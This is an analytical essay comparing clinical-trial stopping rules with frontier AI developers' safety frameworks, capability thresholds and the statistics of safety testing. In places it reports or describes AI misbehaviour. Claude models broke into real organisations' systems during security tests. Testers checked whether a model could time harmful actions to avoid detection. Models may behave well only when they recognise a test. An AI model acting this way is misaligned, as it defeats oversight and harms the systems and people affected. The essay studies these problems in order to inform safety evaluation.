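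Stopping a trial for futility can make investigators abandon a drug that works, though it cannot lead them to claim a benefit that isn't there. The added risk of missing a real effect is small. If a trial had a 10% chance of missing one, a rule that stops the trial whenever conditional power falls to 20% raises that chance to at most 12.5%, however often investigators check the data.

Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, describe a typical case, the SHINE trial of intensive blood sugar control after a stroke. The trial stopped at its fourth interim analysis, after 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients had enrolled. Among patients given intensive control, 20.5% recovered well, compared with 21.6% of those given standard care.

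The LUME-Lung 2 trial of a lung cancer drug stopped for futility when conditional power was about 10%, yet the final analysis showed that the drug significantly delayed the growth of the cancer. The interim calculation was in effect based on a different outcome. It used the investigators' own judgements of whether each cancer had grown, while the final analysis used a central review and had more follow-up.

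The choice of boundary also affects whether a trial stops for futility. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalyzed data from a trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, under several stopping rules. The trial would have stopped for futility at the second interim look under a Pocock-type rule but continued under an O'Brien–Fleming-type rule.

### Stopping for harm

Investigators usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. The protocol for a trial of chloroquine and other drugs against COVID-19, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, set the boundary for benefit at 4.33 with a quarter of the data collected, 2.96 with half and 2.36 with three-quarters. The boundary for serious side effects was about 2.37 at all three points because, according to the protocol, the trial did not aim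 to prove harm definitively.

If investigators stop a trial too late, participants keep taking a drug that injures them. Stopping too soon because of a false alarm may lose a useful drug, but it does not put a useless one on the market. Investigators can also know that they should no longer expose people to a harm without measuring it precisely.

FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) notes, however, that firmer evidence of harm may be appropriate when the drug also seems to be working, because doctors will then have to weigh the harm against the benefit. A low boundary for harm also produces more false alarms, especially when investigators check many kinds of side effect.

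The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows why investigators need a boundary for harm even when nobody expects any. Heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and the FDA had approved the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine because they suppressed the irregular beats. CAST tested whether they also prevented deaths. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) records that 2,309 patients had joined by the end of March 1989. Some doctors thought it unethical to give patients a placebo, and the investigators were so sure of the drugs that they proposed a more lenient test for benefit alone.

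The trial's monitoring committee insisted on a stricter test and, in September 1988, adopted equal boundaries for benefit and harm. It then looked at the results without knowing which group was taking the drugs. In group X, 3 of 576 patients had died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 19 of 571 in group Y. The difference gave a $Z$ of 3.43, which exceeded the 3.22 that the new boundary would have been if it had already been in force. The committee decided not to stop the trial, whichever group was on the placebo.

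By April 1989 the counts were 13 and 35, and $Z$ was 3.22, above the boundary, which was now 2.97. The committee asked which group was which and learned that the 35 were on the drugs. It checked whether someone had mislabelled the pills, whether the groups had differed from the start and whether the harm was confined to one kind of patient. None of these explained the result, and the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide. Even if the drugs had cut sudden deaths and cardiac arrests by a quarter, the trial would have had only about a 10% chance of showing it by then.

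After an average of ten months' follow-up, 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). Every patient in the comparison had responded to one of the drugs with fewer irregular beats, which was the effect the FDA had approved the drugs for.

The investigators continued testing moricizine in a second trial, CAST-II. The committee allowed a 5% risk of a false alarm about harm but only a 2.5% risk of a false claim of benefit. In the first two weeks of treatment, 15 patients on moricizine died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 on placebo. The investigators ended the trial in 1991 because of those early deaths and, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, because there was little chance of showing a long-term benefit.

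### The data monitoring committee

A data monitoring committee is an independent group that sees a trial's interim results and advises the sponsor whether to stop. It usually has three to nine members, including doctors who know the disease, at least one statistician, and sometimes an ethicist. The FDA draft advises that members should have no other financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors and no other role in the trial. It also warns against choosing people with strong views about the treatment. US rules require a committee only for certain emergency trials in which patients cannot give consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious illness.

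The committee compares results between the groups, while the sponsor normally sees only combined figures. In September 1988, a sponsor who saw only combined figures would have known that 22 of CAST's 1,147 patients had died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, but not that 19 of the 22 were in one group. Committees often hold an open session, which the sponsor can attend, to cover matters such as recruitment and missing data. They then hold a closed session attended only by the members and the statistician who prepared the figures. If the committee finds no problems, it may tell the sponsor only that the trial should continue as designed.

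Trials keep interim results secret so that the results don't change how people run the trial or take part in it. If doctors learned halfway through that a drug was doing slightly worse than the control, some would stop enrolling patients, and some patients would stop taking it. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from an international body of drug regulators and companies, warns that such reactions are hard to predict and impossible to adjust for.

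The University of Washington lecturers argue that a trial's committee is less objective when it doesn't know which group is on the drug. CAST's committee members thought that not knowing would make them more objective, but they had to imagine what they would do if either group were on the drug, and this left more room for what they already believed. The decision was much easier once they knew which group it was.

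Committees treat boundaries as guides, partly because a boundary usually covers one outcome, while the decision depends on all of them. A drug may cross the boundary for benefit before enough people have taken it long enough to show whether it is safe, and ICH advises against scheduling an interim analysis that early. Committees may also consider evidence from outside the trial. CIRT tested the anti-inflammatory drug methotrexate in heart patients. When its committee recommended stopping in 2018, the trial still had a conditional power of 28%, above the usual cut-off for futility. But the trial had crossed a separate boundary for lack of benefit, the drug was not reducing inflammation, and similar trials had found smaller effects than CIRT's designers had hoped for.

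A committee may also continue a trial that seems unlikely to show a benefit. By May 2001, the committee for the Women's Health Initiative trials of hormone therapy was convinced that the treatment would not prevent heart disease. Both trials continued because millions of women already took hormones, and an ambiguous result would not have changed what doctors did. Continuing made the results more certain but exposed women in the trials to the treatment's risks for longer. The trial of oestrogen combined with progestin ended in July 2002 because its risks, including breast cancer and heart disease, outweighed its benefits. The trial of oestrogen alone ended in February 2004 because of concern about strokes.

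If a trial's results cross the boundary for benefit, the committee can let the trial continue without increasing the risk of a false positive, but that risk rises if the committee stops the trial before the results reach the boundary and lets the sponsor claim a benefit. The sponsor makes the final decision, but almost always follows the committee's advice.

### Stopping early for benefit

Investigators at 12 sites in Brazil tested thrombectomy, a procedure that removes the clot causing a stroke. They planned to randomise 690 patients to standard care with or without thrombectomy and to measure disability after 90 days. Ciolino and colleagues report that the trial stopped at its first interim look, when 174 patients had completed follow-up. The odds of a better outcome were 2.24 times as high with thrombectomy (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 3.88), with a p-value of 0.004. The investigators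 had chosen a fairly low boundary for stopping early, a one-sided p-value of 0.0125.

Their result corresponds to a $Z$ of about 2.9. With an O'Brien–Fleming-type spending function, the boundary at that look would have been 4.33, and the trial would have continued. The decision to stop looks sound in hindsight. The odds ratio was 2.28 among all 221 patients who had joined by the time enrolment ended. Trials in richer countries had already shown that thrombectomy works, which made a large early effect easier to believe.

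Stopping a trial early for benefit tends to exaggerate the treatment's effect. Interim results vary by chance around the true value, and a trial is most likely to cross its stopping boundary when chance has pushed them up. *The orthopaedic trauma literature* describes a review by Montori and colleagues of 143 trials that had stopped early for benefit. The trials had recruited 63% of their planned patients on average, and half of them had 66 or fewer outcome events. The median trial appeared to cut the risk of the outcome by 47%, more than most treatments achieve, and effects were larger in trials with fewer events.

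Trials of unusually effective treatments are also more likely to stop early, so the pattern alone is not enough to measure the exaggeration. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* avoids this problem by simulating trials with a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations. With up to ten looks at the data under Pocock's rule, the average estimate among trials that reached significance was 0.53.

Defenders of early stopping can point out that the trials in the same simulation that never reached significance gave an average of 0.23, which is too low. Comparing stopped trials with completed ones therefore overstates the problem, because trials with unlucky results are more likely to run to completion. When a reviewer combines all the trials of a treatment and weights each by its number of patients, the errors cancel on average, by Wald's identity. The boundary also limits the risk of claiming a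 nonexistent benefit to 5%.

This is a good answer for someone who can wait for many trials. But a doctor or regulator may have only the one that stopped early, and if the drug has serious side effects, the decision can depend on the size of the benefit. Statisticians have methods for correcting the estimate, and ICH expects sponsors to use them, but according to the textbook, investigators rarely do. High early boundaries reduce the problem by preventing most trials from stopping while the estimate is still very uncertain.

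Readers also need to know that a trial stopped early, and why. *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial* notes that reports of such trials have often left out important information about the decision to stop. The current standard for reporting trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), asks investigators to explain their interim analyses and stopping guidelines.

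### What stopping rules need in order to work

These rules depend on features of clinical trials that are easy to take for granted. Anyone who uses the rules for another purpose, such as testing AI models, has to check whether those features are present.

The investigators must choose the outcome before they see the results. Otherwise they can search through many outcomes for one that crosses the boundary, which raises the risk of a false positive just as repeated looks do. The outcome must also be the one that matters. CAST found that drugs used to suppress irregular heartbeats were killing people, but a trial that counted only irregular heartbeats would have stopped early because the drugs appeared beneficial.

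Trials also need a comparison group. Some of CAST's patients died while doctors were still finding the right drug for them, before the comparison began, and nobody was alarmed because the patients were already ill. Only the difference between the groups revealed the harm. However, a few injuries are so rare without a drug that a single case is evidence that the drug caused it. The FDA draft cites Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction.

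A statistical stopping rule works only if enough events occur. ACTIV-4B, a trial of drugs to prevent blood clots in people with COVID-19 who were not in hospital, stopped after 3 of 558 participants had had a clot, too few to show whether any drug helped. Investigators also need a reasonable forecast of the final number of events, because the boundary depends on what fraction of them has occurred. CAST's committee first expected 425 events and later revised this to 300, so 48 events rose from 11% of the expected total to 16%. With very few events, the normal distribution behind the standard boundaries is a poor approximation, and statisticians use other methods.

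Finally, the boundaries are valid only under a known sampling plan, in which patients enter by the same criteria throughout and results do not influence when anyone analyzes the data. If testers keep changing the prompts they give an AI model and stop when it succeeds, nobody can calculate how often chance alone would have produced that success.

A newer method removes the need to schedule looks at the data in advance. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) applies it to drug trials. An e-value is like the winnings from a series of bets against the claim that a drug does nothing. If the claim is true, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the investigators look and whenever they stop. The method usually requires a larger trial for the same chance of detecting a real effect. The investigators must still fix the outcome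 and the comparison in advance, and set each bet before seeing the data that settle it.

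## What criteria have AI developers written down?

Several AI developers have written down in advance what would make them hold a model back. Most of their rules take an if-then form: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer can't release it until certain safeguards are in place. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the developer must first have protections that such a person can't easily get around.

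People who disagree about the danger can still agree on a rule like this. Someone who doubts that a model will ever help with weapons gives up little by promising to act if one does.

The developer still has to decide what to do when it can't tell whether the model has the capability, or whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic changed how it handled uncertainty about capabilities in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It had relied on tests specified in advance, but began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold, and ambiguous test results counted against the model. Anthropic explained that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

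### From fixed levels to revisable drafts

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI followed with a draft Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to publish similar documents and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

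*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) defended these commitments as early drafts. Research on AI risk could take decades to mature, and Karnofsky argued that companies should meanwhile release their rules, find faults in them and improve them, as they would the first version of a product. He suggested that critics focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises its rules and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed. This is a reasonable way to start, but frequent revision is a good sign only if the company has learned something. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it has, or whether it is loosening a rule that has become inconvenient.

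Some of Anthropic's revisions plausibly reflect learning from experience. The company dropped a requirement for a sixfold buffer between its models and a capability threshold because the science of evaluation was too immature for anyone to determine how large a buffer should be. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months' worth of improvements to six months' worth, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

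Other changes removed promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had just released its first level 3 model, Claude Opus 4, without fully defining level 4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one contained capability thresholds for level 4. The current policy did not contain the detailed "warning sign" tests that the original promise had covered. Anthropic now says in its changelog that it dropped the promise because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, so defining the next level in advance would add complexity for little benefit.

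The largest change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came with version 3.0 in February 2026, when the company separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and ended its promise to pause alone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

### What the texts require

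The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's framework, the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 and xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025. Details of OpenAI's decision procedure and halting rule come from its April 2025 text.

| Company | Example of a threshold | What the company must show | Who decides | Does the text order a halt? |
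|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make weapons that could cause a catastrophe | A "strong argument" that such harm does not become significantly more likely | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Only in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI | "Critical" cyber capability | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Yes: development of a Critical model halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
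| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level", such as enough help to cyberattackers to cause severe additional harm | A safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable | An internal governance body | Release waits for approval of the safety case |
| Meta | The model contributes substantially to a scenario that could end in catastrophe | Safeguards are defined, in place and validated | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Release waits, with further measures if nothing can mitigate a critical risk |
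| xAI | None for capability in this test, which measures behaviour | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | xAI | Release waits until the rate is low enough |

OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capability has two alternative conditions, which OpenAI set out when it placed GPT-6 Astra at that level. A model meets the threshold if it can do either of the following:

- find previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, with no human involved;
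- devise and carry out a new kind of cyberattack from start to finish against hardened targets, when a person has given it only a high-level goal.

Neither condition gives a number, so "many" could mean five systems or fifty. The evidence OpenAI published about Astra concerned a browser, the software engine inside a browser and an operating system. OpenAI appears to have interpreted the vague wording cautiously, but another company, or OpenAI under more commercial pressure, could interpret it less strictly.

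OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model as well as at release, because such a model can do damage before it is released. These safeguards must cover both criminals using the model and the model taking harmful actions that nobody asked for. For less capable models, the main checkpoint is the decision to release.

Meta assigns each model a risk level by testing a version without its safety measures, along with the tools that users are likely to have. It then adds safeguards and assesses the risk that remains. Meta has no fixed set of tests and chooses them based on the model's performance. For example, it would typically run cybersecurity tests on a model that reaches a certain standard of coding. Meta must also make a preliminary assessment before it tries out a more capable model on a small percentage of its users, which a rule covering only full releases would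 not require.

The first version of Meta's framework, from February 2025, reserved its critical level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The second version's test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one. The new wording is stricter, because a model can contribute substantially to an attack that a determined group could also carry out by other means.

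At Anthropic, the people who approve a risk report also decide whether the company's plans for development and release may go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning that other companies' models already impose much of the danger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

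The arrangement differs from a clinical trial, where an independent committee sees the interim results and the sponsor usually does not. Anthropic does share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously. It also pays an outside party to check about once a year whether it has followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

### Lists, arguments and numbers

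The early safety levels were fixed lists of controls. An auditor can check a list item by item, and a company cannot easily convince itself that it has installed a protection when it hasn't. But someone has to write the list before anyone knows how the model could cause harm. Anthropic still uses a list to describe its current protections, which include automated filters, access controls and payments to people who report jailbreaks. For future models, it found lists "overly rigid" and now describes the argument a developer should be able to make.

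The argument a developer must make depends on the threat. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons concerns models that could replace scarce experts, of whom there might be a few hundred in the world. A developer should argue that even a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or misuse a stolen copy. For sabotage by an AI system itself, a developer may at first only need to argue that the model is not capable enough. As models improve, the developer would need to add monitoring, limits on the model's access, and evidence that the model does not tend to deceive people.

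A strong argument can take account of evidence that nobody foresaw, but someone has to judge how strong it is. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree greatly about what good risk assessment is, and would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate. Until such bodies exist, Anthropic decides whether its own arguments are adequate. A drug sponsor also writes the argument for its product, but the FDA decides whether to accept it.

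Anthropic's own plans are also weaker in places than the standard it recommends. For the new-weapons threshold, it promises to extend protections at least as strong as its present ones to more uses of the model. It recommends that the industry meet a higher standard, including security roughly good enough to stop most attacks by state hackers.

xAI chose a number. Its August 2025 framework allowed release if a model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also set a limit on dishonesty of less than 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts what it believes when it has a reason to lie.

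A numerical limit is easy to check, but the 1-in-20 figure gives less protection than it seems to. If a model answers 5% of forbidden requests at random, someone who tries 14 times has a 51% chance of getting an answer:

$$1 - 0.95^{14} = 0.51.$$

Real refusals are not random in this way, because a model may refuse one wording every time and answer another every time. An attacker who searches for a wording that works might therefore do better than this, while one who repeats a refused wording might never succeed. The limit also doesn't specify how many queries the testers must try. They would need 59 refusals in a row to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 20.

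The choice of queries matters even more. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's answer rate of 8.5% would exceed xAI's limit, but these requests were attempts to trick the model, and plain requests would presumably have produced far more refusals. OpenAI also runs separate filters that can block the model's answers. A developer that sets a numerical limit therefore has to define the test, the attacker and the system being tested, and these definitions give the rule much of the complexity of an argument.

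### How the frameworks compare with other industries' rules

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the French non-profit SaferAI, assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%.

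Most of the frameworks did not state in numbers how much risk the company would accept, did not specify the capabilities at which the company would pause development, and included no systematic way to look for unknown risks.

The scores measure documents, so a company may be more or less careful than its framework suggests. Anthropic and Meta have also rewritten their frameworks since the scoring. Karnofsky would object to the scoring standard, because industries such as nuclear power had decades to develop their methods. That is a fair objection to requiring numerical risk limits, since nobody yet has reliable data for calculating the chance of an AI catastrophe. But it does not explain why companies leave out a threshold for pausing, which they could draft roughly and revise like the rest of their frameworks.

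An if-then rule covers only the capabilities that developers anticipated, so a dangerous ability outside the list triggers no action, however strong it is. This gap matters most for models whose abilities are not yet understood. Meta tries to reduce it by holding workshops with outside experts to look for new threats, and its framework lists some possible catastrophes that the company is investigating but cannot yet measure. A developer could go further and require extra testing whenever a model does something unexpected that no existing threshold covers.

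### A threshold that moved

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining a threshold for automated AI research. The worry is that AI systems could speed up the development of their successors until capabilities improve faster than anyone can test them. Anthropic added a threshold for this in October 2024 and split it in two the following March. One applied to models that could do all the work of a junior researcher, and the other to models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

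Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate.
- Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power.
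- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and become three times as efficient with it, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9, or 81, so doubling the rate requires an 81-fold gain in one year, rather than 18-fold.

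Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to double the pace of AI progress, which also depends on computing power and the results of slow experiments. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated, in informal polls and interviews, that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. It also reports that the evaluation organisation METR found the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before.

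Choosing a normal rate is also difficult. An older version of the rule used average progress from 2018 to 2024, and some press accounts, including HeadTopics' *Anthropic impulsa IA autoevolutiva ante alertas de riesgos catastróficos*, still give that baseline. The July text requires a doubling relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The second comparison raises the bar if progress sped up for other reasons before AI began to contribute much.

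Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 to better match its original intention, and again in July to settle an awkward case. Suppose other sources of improvement were running out and would have halved the pace of AI progress, but research done by AI restored the former pace. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress from what it would otherwise have been, but models would be improving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the slowdown from other causes might keep offsetting the acceleration from AI.

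The July revision makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway progress. But it also makes the threshold harder to meet, and a company in the awkward case would already depend on AI for half of its progress, which may reduce its control over its research. The timing adds to the doubt, because the new wording took effect on 8 July and in August Anthropic published a risk report that put its acceleration at less than a factor of two. Outside reviewers examined that claim as it applied to the company's models on 15 July, a week after the change.

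In a clinical trial, investigators who moved a boundary so close to the result would have to defend the trial's validity. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, and the ambiguity was real. But outsiders can't know whether the company would have resolved it the same way if its measured rate had been far below two.

### What Anthropic disclosed in November 2026

METR, which had access to Anthropic's private data, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of the risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations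 still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

In its wider investigation of Anthropic's research, METR estimated that the rate was 1.9 times what it had been before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval contains 2, so the measurement neither showed nor ruled out a doubling. A policy that required Anthropic to rule out a doubling would have treated the threshold as met.

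According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace of progress had barely changed, apart from a single jump. The acceleration became clear when METR included models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider therefore needs access to Anthropic's unreleased models to check whether the company has met its own threshold.

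Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation and was giving a personal opinion.

In documents it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors on 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the AI self-improvement threshold. In the same filing, Anthropic said it did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

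On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on an expected doubling.

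Acting on a forecast is sensible for this kind of risk. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced the models, so a company that waits for a clear trend may act only after the next acceleration has begun. But the forecasts are not public. Zinner notes that METR could not describe some of them because of Anthropic's redactions, and that the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects.

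The determination brings a set of company plans into effect. Anthropic intends to:

- pursue ambitious security research;
- keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- assess Claude's alignment systematically;
- get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them; and
- publish risk reports, with at least one external review.

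It is less clear whether every requirement now applies. The policy's formal rule on external review covers heavily redacted reports about a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. Anthropic has met the threshold as a company but has not said that Mythos 5.2 crosses it. It told investors it was still evaluating the implications.

Critics took the determination as a reason to slow down. HeadTopics reported that on 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of using safety to attract investors and staff while rushing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and said it was extremely urgent to stop or substantially slow development of the most advanced AI.

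Anthropic says it is already slowing down. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei compared the company to a driver who could go 200 miles an hour but chooses 90 and puts the difference into safety. He promised to pace training and release, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe and will stay under human control.

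The July policy contains a narrower promise. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it must delay its own until it can make a strong argument for safety. It must also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. If competitors are close behind and some of them are careless, the policy permits a delay but does not require one.

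## What can tests show about a capability that is not yet understood?

A capability threshold is useful only if testers can tell whether a model is above or below it. A single success shows that the model is above it, but repeated failures may not be enough to show that it is below.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence of inability

How much testers learn from a failure depends on how often a capable model would have failed the same tests. Suppose they start with a probability $p$ that the model has the capability, and their tests would miss the capability with probability $m$. If the model fails every test, the probability that it has the capability falls to

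$$\frac{pm}{pm + (1 - p)}.$$

If $p$ is 30% and the tests would miss the capability only 5% of the time, not finding it lowers the probability that the model has it to 2%. If the tests would miss it half the time, the probability falls only to 18%, and if they would miss it 90% of the time, only to 28%.

Testers rarely know $m$, but they can check whether their method finds cases they already know about. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for occasions when Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. While collecting records for METR, it noticed that it had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and it found a fourth break-in there. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts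 and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew by then what these incidents looked like, so they were probably easier to find than unfamiliar ones would be.

Sometimes testers know that their elicitation was poor. One test checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions well enough to avoid detection. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the testers elicited so little from the model that they doubted the result, and they had no other test to use. Mowshowitz would assume that future models have the ability. That is a reasonable default when a test is this weak, but the developer's other protections must then be good enough for a model that has it.

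Benchmarks also become less informative when they saturate, meaning that models score close to the maximum. Failing an easy test is fairly good evidence that a model cannot do a harder task of the same kind, but passing it does not show whether the model can. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and the company was less sure of its conclusion that the risk was low.

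Developers can survey their own staff when tests saturate, but these surveys can also be wrong. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research in any domain. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key domain. That evidence is sound, but it was not available when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model.

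Even a correct test result can become outdated. Anthropic (2026) notes that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first policy in September 2023. They have since gained the ability to browse the web, run code and take long series of actions. A finding that a chatbot could not complete an attack is weak evidence that the same model would fail with a code editor and a network connection.

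### How much a run of clean tests rules out

Testers can put a number on their remaining doubt when they are counting failures in many similar tasks. Suppose a model completes $n$ tasks without once doing what the testers are worried about. If its true failure rate is $r$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-r)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

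The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. At a 1% failure rate, ten million tasks would produce 100,000 failures.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still compatible with them | Failures at that rate in ten million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1.4 million |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
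| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The bound is a worst case, and the true rate might be zero. Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on the kind of failure. A company can tolerate 100,000 clumsy answers, but not 100,000 attempts to damage its customers' systems. To lower the bound to one failure in ten million tasks, testers would need to run 30 million tests without a failure, three times the number of tasks. Counting failures in tests therefore can't, on its own, rule out rare but disastrous failures.

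The same arithmetic is even less reassuring when the concern is misuse. If a model fails in 300 attempts to break into a system, its chance of success on each attempt could still be 1%. An attacker who makes 300 attempts would then have a 95% chance of breaking in at least once.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose testers write ten scenarios and reword each one 30 times to get 300 tests. If the model treats all rewordings of a scenario alike, the 300 tests provide only as much information as ten, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%. The calculation further assumes that the grader notices every failure. If the grader notices only half of them, the bound doubles from 1% to 2%.

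Developers can invalidate the 3/n bound by using the tests to improve the model. If a model fails five of 300 tasks and the developer trains it on those five until it passes, a second run with no failures shows mainly that the training worked on those tasks. The developer needs new tests to get a new bound. Like the stopping boundaries of a clinical trial, the bound holds only if testers set the test plan before they see the results.

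### When tests do not resemble use

The most doubtful assumption is that the test tasks are a fair sample of the tasks people will give the model. Testers can try to imitate real use, but they have to guess how people will use a new model. Attackers make that guess less reliable because they look for unusual requests on which the model fails.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Suppose a model recognises 240 of the 300 tests and behaves well in those regardless of what it would do in real use. Only the other 60 provide information about real use, and the bound rises to 5%. If the model recognises all 300, the tests provide no bound.

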